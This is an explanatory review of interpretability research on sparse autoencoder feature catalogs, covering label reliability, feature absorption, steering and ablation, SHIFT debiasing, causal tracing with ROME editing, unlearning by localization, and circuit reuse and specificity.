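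Asking people to rate a label against a feature's strongest examples has the same weakness. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* points out that this measures only *recall*, the share of those examples that the label covers. A label as broad as "text" would have perfect recall. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) adds that such ratings miss the weaker activations. It instead has crowdworkers help estimate the correlation between the label and the feature's activations over all inputs.

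In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) showed that a good score can be misleading. They tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL by checking whether each neuron fired on all the texts that fit its label and on no others. Even the most confident labels had high error rates. Neurons are often polysemantic, so a short label for one was likely to fail. SAE features are supposed to be less polysemantic, but the question of whether labels accurately predict firing arose for them too.

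### Features that stay silent

A catalog entry shows where a feature fires but not where it fails to fire. A reader who sees ten passages about watermelons will expect the feature to fire on an eleventh. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fire on such new passages. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activate it and asked for ten similar ones. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

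They applied this to an SAE with about a million entries, from the Gemma Scope suite for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on an automated test, 82 (6 percent) fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. For those 82 features, a reader who relied on the entry to predict firing would be wrong at least half the time on texts that seem to fit it.

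The new passages might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. Of 62 generated passages on which a feature had failed to fire, the judges rated 79 percent indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83 percent of genuine examples. The features had therefore failed to fire on text where people would expect them to.

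The 6 percent figure probably makes the catalog as a whole look more reliable than it is. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features but kept only 2,061, leaving out those that fired too rarely and those that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew from 65,000 entries to a million, so although a larger catalog divides the model's activity more finely, its entries are less reliable for predicting which new texts will make a feature fire.

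One known reason a feature doesn't fire where its catalog entry suggests it should is *feature absorption*. Tian and colleagues credit its discovery to Chanin and colleagues and give the example of a mathematics feature that stops firing when a more specific algebra feature fires. The SAE's loss function encourages this because it adds a penalty of λ for every active feature. Representing a passage about algebra with both features adds 2λ. If the direction of the algebra feature also contains what algebra shares with other mathematics, that feature can represent the passage alone, which adds only λ. Training then favors a mathematics feature that doesn't fire on algebra.

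If absorption keeps a "mathematics" feature from firing on algebra, its catalog entry would still show passages about geometry and arithmetic that all fit the label. Readers could discover the gap by testing their own texts on Neuronpedia, but only if they thought to try algebra. Absorption also makes it risky to infer that a concept is absent because its feature doesn't fire. A reader who used this feature to check whether a model was processing mathematics would miss the algebra.

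Another catalog of the same model might not contain the feature at all. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When each SAE had 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of them were shared between SAEs. The share was higher for SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty.

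A reader can predict when a listed feature will fire despite seed-dependence, because the published SAE is fixed. But seed-dependence affects what the reader can conclude about the model from that prediction. The 70 percent of features that don't recur may still describe real structure, just as two maps may divide the same country into different regions. Even so, a reader who has learned one catalog thoroughly has partly learned the arbitrary results of one training run, and would have to learn much of another catalog from scratch.

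### Whether the label, the feature or the reader is at fault

When a reader is bad at predicting when a feature fires, the label may be wrong, the feature may have no short description, or the reader may lack the skill to use a good entry. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a single prediction score does not distinguish between them.

Labels can be worse than the examples they summarize. In early trials, Tian and colleagues added automatic descriptions to the examples they gave the language model, and the passages it wrote became less likely to activate the feature. They attribute this to descriptions that were too general or imprecise. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models had to predict a classifier's output from a list of the concepts it uses. In five of six comparisons, they did better when given each concept's most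 characteristic words than when given a description written by a language model. In such cases, the label leaves out some of the information in the catalog, so better labels would help.

Better labels won't help if the feature has no short description. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features tied to a coherent group of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Using only the weights of the model and the SAE, they tested whether the ten tokens a feature promotes most are similar in spelling and meaning, and whether its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24 percent of features passed both tests in Gemma 2 2B and 26 percent in Gemma 2 9B. The rest may have other effects, such as changing which positions the next layer's attention heads attend to.

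Those percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer, and stricter thresholds would have given lower figures. A feature could also have a clear meaning in context, such as sarcasm, without promoting any particular group of words. The percentages therefore don't estimate how many features can be described, but they do make it unsafe to assume that every entry with a fluent label describes something that has a name.

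Paulo and Belrose hold that a feature is readable if people can tell where it fires, even by intuition and without a short verbal description. Naur thought documents could not pass on this kind of recognition, but a catalog can try to teach it through examples, and the intruder test measures whether it succeeds. On one in seven features, even the people who had trained the SAEs scored below 30 percent, so with that number of examples, the catalog mostly failed to teach them to recognize those features.

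A good catalog entry can score badly because its reader is weak. On the same intruder task, Llama 3.1 8B scored 27 percent, barely above guessing. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores closely tracked the human ones but were mostly lower. When Tian and colleagues inspected features with high sensitivity and low label scores, they found that most made sense to a person and that the automated scoring had been at fault. Differences in skill between people seem to matter less at this level, judging by the experts and lay people in Borowski and colleagues' study. But matching pictures draws on abilities that everyone has, and programmers would presumably be better than other readers at predicting a feature that fires on a particular construction in C++.

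Researchers can tell the three causes apart by giving several readers the same feature, sometimes with its label and sometimes with only examples. If readers do well with the examples but badly with the label, the problem is the label. If some readers succeed and others fail with the same material, the problem is reader skill. If even practiced readers fail with plenty of examples, the feature probably has no pattern that people can grasp, or fires too erratically to follow one. None of the studies above made all of these comparisons on the same features.

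### Language models that ignore the explanation

Language models can also stand in for people in the larger task of predicting a model's output. Poché and colleagues studied what information these stand-ins use. A language model read an explanation of a classifier, such as one that sorted biographies by profession or film reviews by sentiment, and then predicted the classifier's answers to new texts. The classifier had been wrong in half of the test cases, so a stand-in that always gave the correct answer would match it only 50 percent of the time.

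On several tasks, stand-ins that had seen only the category names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behavior, matched the classifier more than 70 percent of the time. That required sharing at least 40 percent of its errors. Presumably the same texts confuse both. Explanations slightly raised the scores of three of the four stand-ins and lowered those of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. They helped most clearly on a task with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where guessing from general knowledge worked worst.

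The quality of the explanation often made no difference to the stand-ins' scores. In one set of biographies, an SAE produced a concept for dentists with the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". A cruder method produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" and listed it as evidence against the category. The stand-ins averaged 71.2 percent with either method.

Replacing the category names with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on can stop the stand-ins from guessing, but Poché and colleagues found that it creates another loophole. They wrote an explanation that named the profession behind each numbered class but contained nothing about how the classifier works, and it beat every real method. An explanation can therefore earn a high prediction score by revealing what the class labels mean, so a prediction test needs a control for this as well as the no-explanation baseline that Barez and colleagues propose.

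In a test reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, AI agents read a transcript of a model's behavior and judged whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behavior. The correct answers were already known from experiments on the model. Some agents could also use a tool that read the model's activations, such as an SAE, but none of them did better than a strong baseline, an agent that had only the transcript.

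This negative result is the closest available to a test of whether features help predict a language model's behavior. The features may still carry useful information, since the transcript may already contain most of the evidence these judgments need, or the agents may have been unskilled at reading activations. Testing the researchers who built the tools on the same judgments, with and without the tools, would help decide between these explanations.

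## Changing behavior by editing catalogued features

A reader who knows when a feature fires may still not know what changing it will do. Features are easy to change, because each catalog entry corresponds to a direction that software can add to or subtract from a model's activations. It is harder to choose features that change the model's behavior as intended without changing anything else. In the most favorable experiment, researchers examined 67 features and removed most of a classifier's gender bias. In later tests, simpler methods did about as well, and some features had labels that did not predict their effects.

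### Steering and ablation

*Steering* means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activations while the model runs. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, write it as

h_steered = h + c · w/‖w‖

where h is the activation vector at one token, w is the feature's column in the SAE's decoder matrix, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction, so c alone sets the size of the change. If h = (3, 1), w = (0, 2) and c = 4, the direction is (0, 1) and the steered activation is (3, 5). A negative c pushes the other way. The software makes the same addition at every token, whether or not the feature was active there.

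Ablating a feature disturbs the model less. The software subtracts f · w, where f is the feature's current value, so it changes nothing at tokens where f is 0. If f is 0.5 in the example, ablation turns (3, 1) into (3, 0).

A standard catalog entry doesn't include a recommended value for c. At the layers that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the average activation vector had a length of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. Setting c to 400 would make a moderate change in the Qwen model but overwhelm the rest of the activation in the Llama model. They cite earlier work by Durmus and colleagues, who found a "sweet spot" for c outside which the model's abilities suffered. Durmus and colleagues also found that steering affected things they had not meant to change. A reader has to find the usable range of c by trial and error on the model itself.

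### Removing gender from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to decide whether the subject of a short professional biography was a professor or a nurse. Because all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, sorting by gender worked as well as sorting by profession, and the classifier learned to rely on gender.

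They then changed the classifier with a procedure called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming):

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the biased data, and keep the features that matter most.
2. Read each of these features and judge whether it has anything to do with the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with the ablations in place.

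The first step approximates the effect of ablating each feature, because ablating every feature separately would take too long. It multiplies the slope of the score with respect to a feature by the change in the feature's value. If raising a feature by 1 would raise the score by 0.2, and the feature's value is 3, then setting the feature to zero should lower the score by about 0.6. The slope may vary between the feature's value and zero, so the researchers measured it at ten points in that range.

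This left 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the passages that activated it most strongly and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. One feature fired on words about women in women's biographies and promoted "husband" and "née", so they removed it. Another fired on "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it. They removed 55 of the 67.

The table gives the results, in percent, on a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender accuracy is the percentage of the classifier's answers that would be right if "professor" meant "man" and "nurse" meant "woman", so the ideal is 50. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

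| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Because the four groups are equally large, the first row implies that the original classifier was right about 99 percent of the time on male professors and female nurses, and about 25 percent of the time on the other two groups. After SHIFT and retraining, its results came close to those of the ideal in the last row, a classifier trained on balanced data.

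Having people interpret the features helped a good deal. For comparison, Marks and colleagues had a program use the balanced data to pick the 55 features that contributed most to gender accuracy. Removing either set gave 88.5 percent profession accuracy, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9 percent with the program's choices, compared with 76.0 percent with the features people had chosen without balanced data. When the researchers tried the procedure with neurons instead of features, they could interpret hardly any of them and gave up.

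However, the readers were the same researchers who had trained the SAEs. They recruited outside raters from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety. These raters gave the classifier's features an average of 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for its neurons, but they did not choose which features to remove. They probably could have, because deciding that "née" is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse takes ordinary knowledge of the world and little skill in interpretability. If so, the catalog's contents would be enough for most readers to make this edit, though it is an unusually easy one.

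### Deleting the words instead

The forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* argues that the task was too easy to show that SAEs are useful. Its author repeated the edit but removed only 10 of the 55 features, those directly after the embedding, the step that turns each token into a vector. These features can represent little more than individual tokens, because the model has not yet combined any words at that point. Removing these 10 gave 85.6 percent accuracy and 72.3 percent for the worst group, while removing the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 percent.

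The author then tried a method without SAEs, deleting pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs." from the biased training data and training a new classifier. It reached 93.7 percent accuracy overall and 89.2 percent for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. But this classifier used activations from an earlier layer than Marks and colleagues had used, and at their layer, deleting the words gave only 86.5 percent accuracy. Someone without balanced test data might not have known which layer to choose, so the comparison somewhat favors the simpler method. It still shows that a person who already suspects the classifier relies on gender doesn't need a catalog here.

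A commenter on the post accepted this criticism but distinguished whether SHIFT works as intended from whether it beats simpler methods. SHIFT did not beat simpler methods, but the experiment did show that ablating features can remove enough information about gender to change what the classifier learns. The commenter also worried that SHIFT might have worked only because it amounted to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever deleting words fails. The commenter thought only experiments on harder tasks could settle this, and saw very weak evidence that SHIFT would succeed on them.

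The post mentions follow-up studies that had promising results with more complex data, but calls their settings fairly artificial. It proposes tests closer to practical needs, such as making a model less sycophantic by removing features from the reward model used to train it. Deleting words would help little there, because flattery and honest agreement can use the same words.

### A list of features is not yet an explanation

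Marks and colleagues called the 67 features a circuit, and their method also estimates how strongly the features influence one another. SHIFT needs only the list of features, and a person judges each one separately, so it can succeed even if the connections between features explain nothing.

An independent team reimplemented the algorithm to test the connections on GPT-2 small. They tried to explain how the model continues five ordinary phrases, beginning with the feature that most directly influenced the next word. In two cases, this feature matched the model's top prediction, promoting closing parentheses after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted surnames that go with Michael, which is relevant but doesn't explain why the model predicted Jordan.

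Even in the two successful cases, the features further back did not help. The team could not interpret most of them, and the rest seemed to respond to casual exclamations. They concluded that ordinary SAEs, each of which approximates the model's activity at one place, cannot be linked into fully explanatory circuits. They expected better results from tools that span several layers, such as those behind Anthropic's attribution graphs.

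Five prompts are a small sample, and the team looked mainly at the single strongest feature in each. But a circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand also left much unexplained. It describes how Pythia-70M makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They limited the circuit to 86 nodes to keep the diagram readable, which lowered its faithfulness to 0.21. Larger circuits were more faithful but would have taken longer to annotate.

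### Comparisons with prompts and probes

The 2025 benchmark AxBench compared steering with prompting and other ordinary methods. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that simple baselines outperformed steering with SAE features on this benchmark.

The same result holds in a milder form for image classifiers. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) used SAE features to decide which of a network's weights to shrink. Suppressing the main "church" feature cut the network's accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected other classes. An existing weight-editing method that uses no SAE did about as well. Flovik argues that the feature-based edit has other advantages, such as letting users vary its strength and measure how much a prediction depends on the feature.

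Other comparisons test how well methods detect a concept in a network's activations. The usual baseline is a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector and predicts that the concept is present if the sum is high enough. It learns the weights from labeled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares such baselines with probes trained on SAE feature values across many datasets. The SAE probes did better on some datasets but worse on average under every kind of condition in the study. Combining them with the baselines brought no consistent gain over combining the baselines alone.

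Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025. They trained detectors of harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on requests unlike those in the training data. Detectors built on SAE features did worse than linear probes, although features that stand for real concepts might be expected to carry over to new data especially well. This result was one reason the team deprioritized fundamental research on SAEs.

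These results are about detecting concepts, but they also bear on editing. If a linear probe detects traces of a concept that the features miss, ablating those features will probably leave some of the concept in the model. The comparisons mainly test whether the SAE has isolated the concept. They provide less evidence about what readers learn from the catalog, since a program can choose the features for a probe without anyone reading an entry.

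SAEs may often fail to recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on artificial data built from known features. Three of four current SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of these features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than artificial ones. Still, a catalog whose SAE reconstructs activations fairly well could be missing most of the features that someone would want to change.

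Some results favor editing features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* cites an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which ablating SAE features worked better than baseline methods at preventing a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text, when labeled examples were scarce. In such a case, a few well-chosen features can make up for missing data. But the paper notes that each of the favorable results, including those of Marks and colleagues, comes from a single example, and that their baselines vary in rigor.

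### Finding concepts nobody was looking for

All these baselines, whether deleting gendered words, training a probe or writing a prompt, require knowing in advance which concept to look for. Defenders of feature catalogs can reply that the catalogs are mainly useful for revealing concepts nobody had thought of, so it is unfair to judge them by how well they work on known ones. The commenter on the SHIFT post argued similarly that, unlike deleting words, reading the features can expose a false correlation nobody had noticed.

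SHIFT's design supports the argument, since none of its steps is specific to gender. If the nurses in the training data had all worked in one city, a reader of the features might have noticed one for the city's name and removed it in the same way. But in the experiment, the researchers had put the gender correlation into the data themselves, so they knew what they would find. To test discovery, someone would have to hide a correlation from the people reading the features and compare their success with that of people using other tools, including reading the training data.

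The evidence so far gives this reply only limited support. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs at first seemed good at revealing false correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods then achieved similar results. A follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs repeatedly "tricked" the researchers, who had wanted SAEs to win. The advantage disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline. Their comparisons cover a few settings, so catalogs may still be the better tool where people have no idea what to look for.

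If catalogs are useful mainly for discovery, they help with some of the abilities on Naur's list more than others. An entry can help a reader explain what a part of the network responds to, and so notice that a classifier is using gender. To respond to a demand for change, the reader also needs to know what the model will do once the feature is removed.

### When the label does not predict the effect

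A feature's label describes where the feature fires, so raising the feature may not make the model produce what the label names, and removing it may not make the model stop. Flovik found a "tower" feature that fired on pictures of churches and of old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the network worse at recognizing petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the network can also recognize a church by its stained glass or steeple. The network also became slightly better at recognizing chain saws. The pictures suggested that recognition of both churches and petrol pumps would suffer, and gave no reason to expect a change for chain saws.

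Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature of the language model Qwen3-1.7B that they had labeled "AI self-disclaimer". The passages that activated it most strongly typically began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They steered the feature while asking the model questions such as "Are you sentient?", and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer.

| Steering coefficient c | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
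|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Lowering the feature makes disclaimers rarer, as its label suggests. Raising it also makes them rarer, although the label suggests they would become more common, or at least no rarer. At +500, the model began to answer like a philosopher pondering the nature of thought.

But much of this text was damaged. At +500, only 12 of 96 answers passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Steering did less damage in Gemma 2 2B, where the researchers lowered a similar feature and nearly nine in ten answers were still fluent. Disclaimers fell from 97.2 to 61.1 percent of answers, as the label would suggest. However, the share of answers written as "we" rose from 5.6 to 100 percent, a side effect the label did not suggest.

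It is unclear how often labels mislead in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 of the Qwen model's features and found no further case in which steering replaced one fluent style with another. They attribute this partly to the model's text breaking down before such a switch could appear. Another feature, with a label about humans creating art, behaved more simply. Philosophical vocabulary became more common as they turned the feature up from its lowest setting, except for a small decline at the highest.

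Features can also have combined effects that don't appear in their separate entries. The disclaimer feature and two others, labeled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos", seemed unrelated to cooking, and the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup when any one of them was lowered by 500. When the researchers lowered all three together, 4 of 12 recipes kept their headings and layout but had meaningless codes instead of ingredients. Across all the test prompts, this happened in 7 of 72 answers.

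Lowering three features changes the activations more than lowering one, so the size of the change alone might have caused the damage. To test this, the researchers tried random directions, scaled to distort the activations about equally, and found the same kind of damage in only 6 of 2,400 answers. They also tried five other sets of three features, which often damaged the text in other ways but never produced the codes. Nothing in the catalog indicated that removing the three features to stop a model from writing about consciousness might also damage its recipes.

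Such damage is easy to overlook. Researchers often check steered text with a program that detects very short answers or a word repeated many times in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found cases in which this check flagged no damage, even though the text had only about a third of its usual variety of words. An editing test that relied on this check would pass edits that had ruined the model's writing.

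Labels should match effects most closely for features that fire on a single word and its variants, since what these features represent is hard to get wrong. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for such features among 3.9 million in Neuronpedia's catalogs and ablated them in several models. They ran 208 tests, one for each layer of each combination of model and SAE suite. In 178 of them, removing single-word features lowered that word's logit significantly more than removing comparable features did. For this simplest kind of feature, the label usually predicts the direction of the effect.

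The size of the effect depends on the type of word and the layer. Removing a feature for a number or digit lowered that token's logit by 0.52 on average, which cuts its odds by about 40 percent if nothing else changes. For common nouns, the average drop was 0.06, or about 6 percent. Cho and colleagues call the features causally necessary, but a model that loses one of the noun features can evidently still produce the noun. In Gemma 2 2B, removing features in late layers lowered the word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as removing them in early layers, where the main effect was to disturb the layers that followed.

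The effect also varied with the SAE suite. With Llama Scope, 96 to 98 percent of the words kept roughly the same rank among the model's predictions after the ablation, apparently because other features compensated. With Gemma Scope, 62 to 91 percent did. The suites were built for different language models, which may explain some of the difference. A fairer comparison used two SAE suites for the same Gemma models and matched 627 pairs of features that stood for the same words. Ablating the feature from one suite still disturbed later layers more than ablating its counterpart from the other. Two catalogs of the same model can therefore contain features with the same label but different effects, and Cho and colleagues advise repeating the ablation tests after switching suites, before relying on an edit.

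## Editing a model by the location of a behavior

Steering a feature changes a model's activations while it runs. A circuit diagram could guide a more lasting edit, one that changes only the weights of the parts that compute a behavior. This assumes that the best place to edit a behavior is where the model computes it. Researchers call the search for that place *localization*, and they have tested the assumption mostly on simple facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in.

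### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced *causal tracing*, a form of patching that takes three runs of the model:

1. Run a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save all the activations.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" and run the model again. It can no longer tell what the subject is, so "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
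3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one of the saved activations and see how much of Seattle's probability returns.

Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and found that restoring activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a large effect on the probability of the right answer. Restoring the outputs of MLP blocks there, in several adjacent layers at once, raised that probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that these MLP blocks look up facts about a subject as the model reads its name.

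They tested this with an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes a new fact into a single MLP block. ROME treats the block's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that returns the value Wk when given the key k. The key is the block's internal activation at the end of the subject's name, and the new value v is a vector that makes the model give the new answer. In simplified form, the edit is

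W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose k is (1, 0), the memory returns (2, 1) for it, and the new fact requires (5, 1). The edit adds (3, 0) to the output for this key. The output for the perpendicular key (0, 1) stays the same, but the output for (0.6, 0.8), which might stand for a similar subject, shifts by (1.8, 0). The full formula reduces this interference by using statistics about the other keys the block receives.

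ROME worked well on CounterFact, a set of false statements that Meng and colleagues wrote for testing edits. After an edit, the model GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.9 percent of cases, and in 99.1 percent with rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the right answer the higher probability 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.0 percent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 10.3 percent.

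"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" reports that the editing method ROME worked best in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, at the end of the subject's name, where tracing had shown the largest effects. The paper takes this as evidence that it correctly describes where and how the model stores facts.

### Whether tracing finds the best layer to edit

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) made it fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J could already complete correctly, traced each one, and edited it separately at each of nine layers. Many of the facts appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually edit, so one might expect edits to those layers to fail for those facts.

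They measured a layer's tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored activations around that layer. For the Space Needle, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a layer raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. They scored an edit by how far it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

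Tracing effects were a poor guide to where to edit. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for kinds of editing with less uniform scores. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five problems, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation in scores, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most clearly on an editing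 task that copied the tracing set-up, including its noise, but that task has little practical use.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact, but only some of them do. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. In that case, tracing may correctly show which activations carry a fact without showing which weights to change. Tracing results averaged across facts had still led Meng and colleagues to a good region for editing, but tracing a single fact gave no further help in choosing a layer.

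A successful edit is weak evidence that a diagram is right. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines an earlier claim that certain attention heads control whether a model answers truthfully. With the original editing method, the chosen heads looked very different from random ones. But when the researchers searched for the best possible edit, 16 random heads often worked just as well as the chosen ones.

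### Editing the lookup

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that localization does not help when it considers only the model's output. In their account, recalling a fact takes two stages. MLP blocks in fairly early layers add information about the subject to the residual stream, and later parts extract the answer and put it in the required form. Methods such as causal tracing tend to pick out components from the extraction stage. An edit there may suppress the answer to one kind of question but leave the information available for other kinds.

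They tested this on facts about which sport an athlete plays, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. To find the lookup stage, they trained linear probes to read the athlete's sport from each layer's activations. In Gemma 7B the probes' accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7, so they treated the MLP blocks in those layers as the lookup stage.

They then trained the models to forget which athletes play basketball, allowing only certain parts to change. The table gives the percentage of basketball players whose sport the model still got right. Training used the completion format. The multiple-choice test offered four sports, so guessing would score 25 percent.

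| Parts allowed to change | Completion | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLP blocks | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| Parts found by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |
| Parts found by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| All MLP blocks | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| Random parts | 95.2 | 82.2 |

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each part of a model without actually patching it. Someone who used it here would have thought the edit was perfect until they asked the question in another form. Editors who used either output-based map did much worse on the multiple-choice test than editors who had no map and could change the whole model.

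Using the lookup map has a smaller advantage over using no map in this table, but the advantage was large in another task. When Guo and colleagues gave selected athletes a new sport, models edited at the lookup stage chose it in multiple-choice questions over 40 percentage points more often than models edited in any other way. They also retrained edited models on the true sports of half the athletes, after which knowledge of the other half returned for up to 63 percent with edits guided by causal tracing and about 20 percent with lookup edits. This test is weaker evidence for the map because edits to the whole model or to random parts did nearly as well as lookup edits.

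Guo and colleagues took the two-stage account partly from a study of facts about athletes in Pythia 2.8B, in which Neel Nanda and others had identified the layers involved. Those layer numbers didn't apply to other models, so Guo and colleagues repeated the probing in each one. For CounterFact, they had to use path patching instead of probes because the answers don't fall into a few categories. They also found attention heads that might take part in the lookup, but left them out because earlier studies had attributed the main role to MLP blocks. Like the researchers who repaired GPT-2 medium, they knew from published work what to look for but needed new experiments to find it. They also had help from Nanda, who commented on drafts of their paper.

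None of these studies could check a map against the true location of a fact, because nobody knew it. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using one localization method to grade another shows only whether the two agree. It proposes a testbed in which researchers choose which weights will store certain knowledge before training the model on that knowledge. It also cites a 2025 study in which Lee and colleagues, like Hase and colleagues, found no causal link between successful editing and the parameters that localization methods select. The advantage that Guo and colleagues found may therefore be specific to their way of locating the lookup.

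### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

Editing the right place can still damage other behaviors that depend on the same parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how often this happens across six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a multiple-choice task about colors, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

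For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked a model's parts by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10 percent. The task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the examples. They did this first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, then with single MLP neurons. They ranked the parts with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both use gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

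*Reuse* is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Suppose three examples of addition have the circuits {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, E} and {A, B, D, F}. Only A, B, C and D appear in at least half of them, so they form the task's circuit. They make up all of the first example's circuit and three quarters of each of the others, so reuse is 0.83.

The *specificity gap* measures how much more removing a task's own circuit lowers accuracy at that task than removing other tasks' circuits does. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy at addition by 60 points, and removing the circuits of other tasks lowers it by 58 points on average, the gap is 2 points. The *Jaccard overlap* of two circuits is the number of parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. If the circuit for Boolean logic is {A, B, C, G} and it shares three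 parts with the addition circuit, the two have five distinct parts combined and their overlap is 0.6.

| Parts | Ranking method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur from one example to the next, but removing a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task barely more than removing another task's circuit. The 5.4-point gap comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. Removing a neuron circuit hurts its own task much more than other tasks, but only a few of the neurons that matter for one example matter for most examples. This contrast between the two kinds of circuit remained when Li and Subramani replaced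 activations with averages instead of zeros.

The circuits' size partly explains their low specificity. With EAP-IG, the average example circuit contained 20 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, depending on the task, and 17 to 28 of the 28 in Llama 3.2 3B. Removing that many blocks would probably ruin almost any ability, so specificity could hardly be high. However, circuits half the size were mostly no more specific.

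Li and Subramani also removed parts that belonged to only one of two tasks' circuits. This usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained the parts. The exception was addition, where removing the parts found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and by 25 percent on the other tasks.

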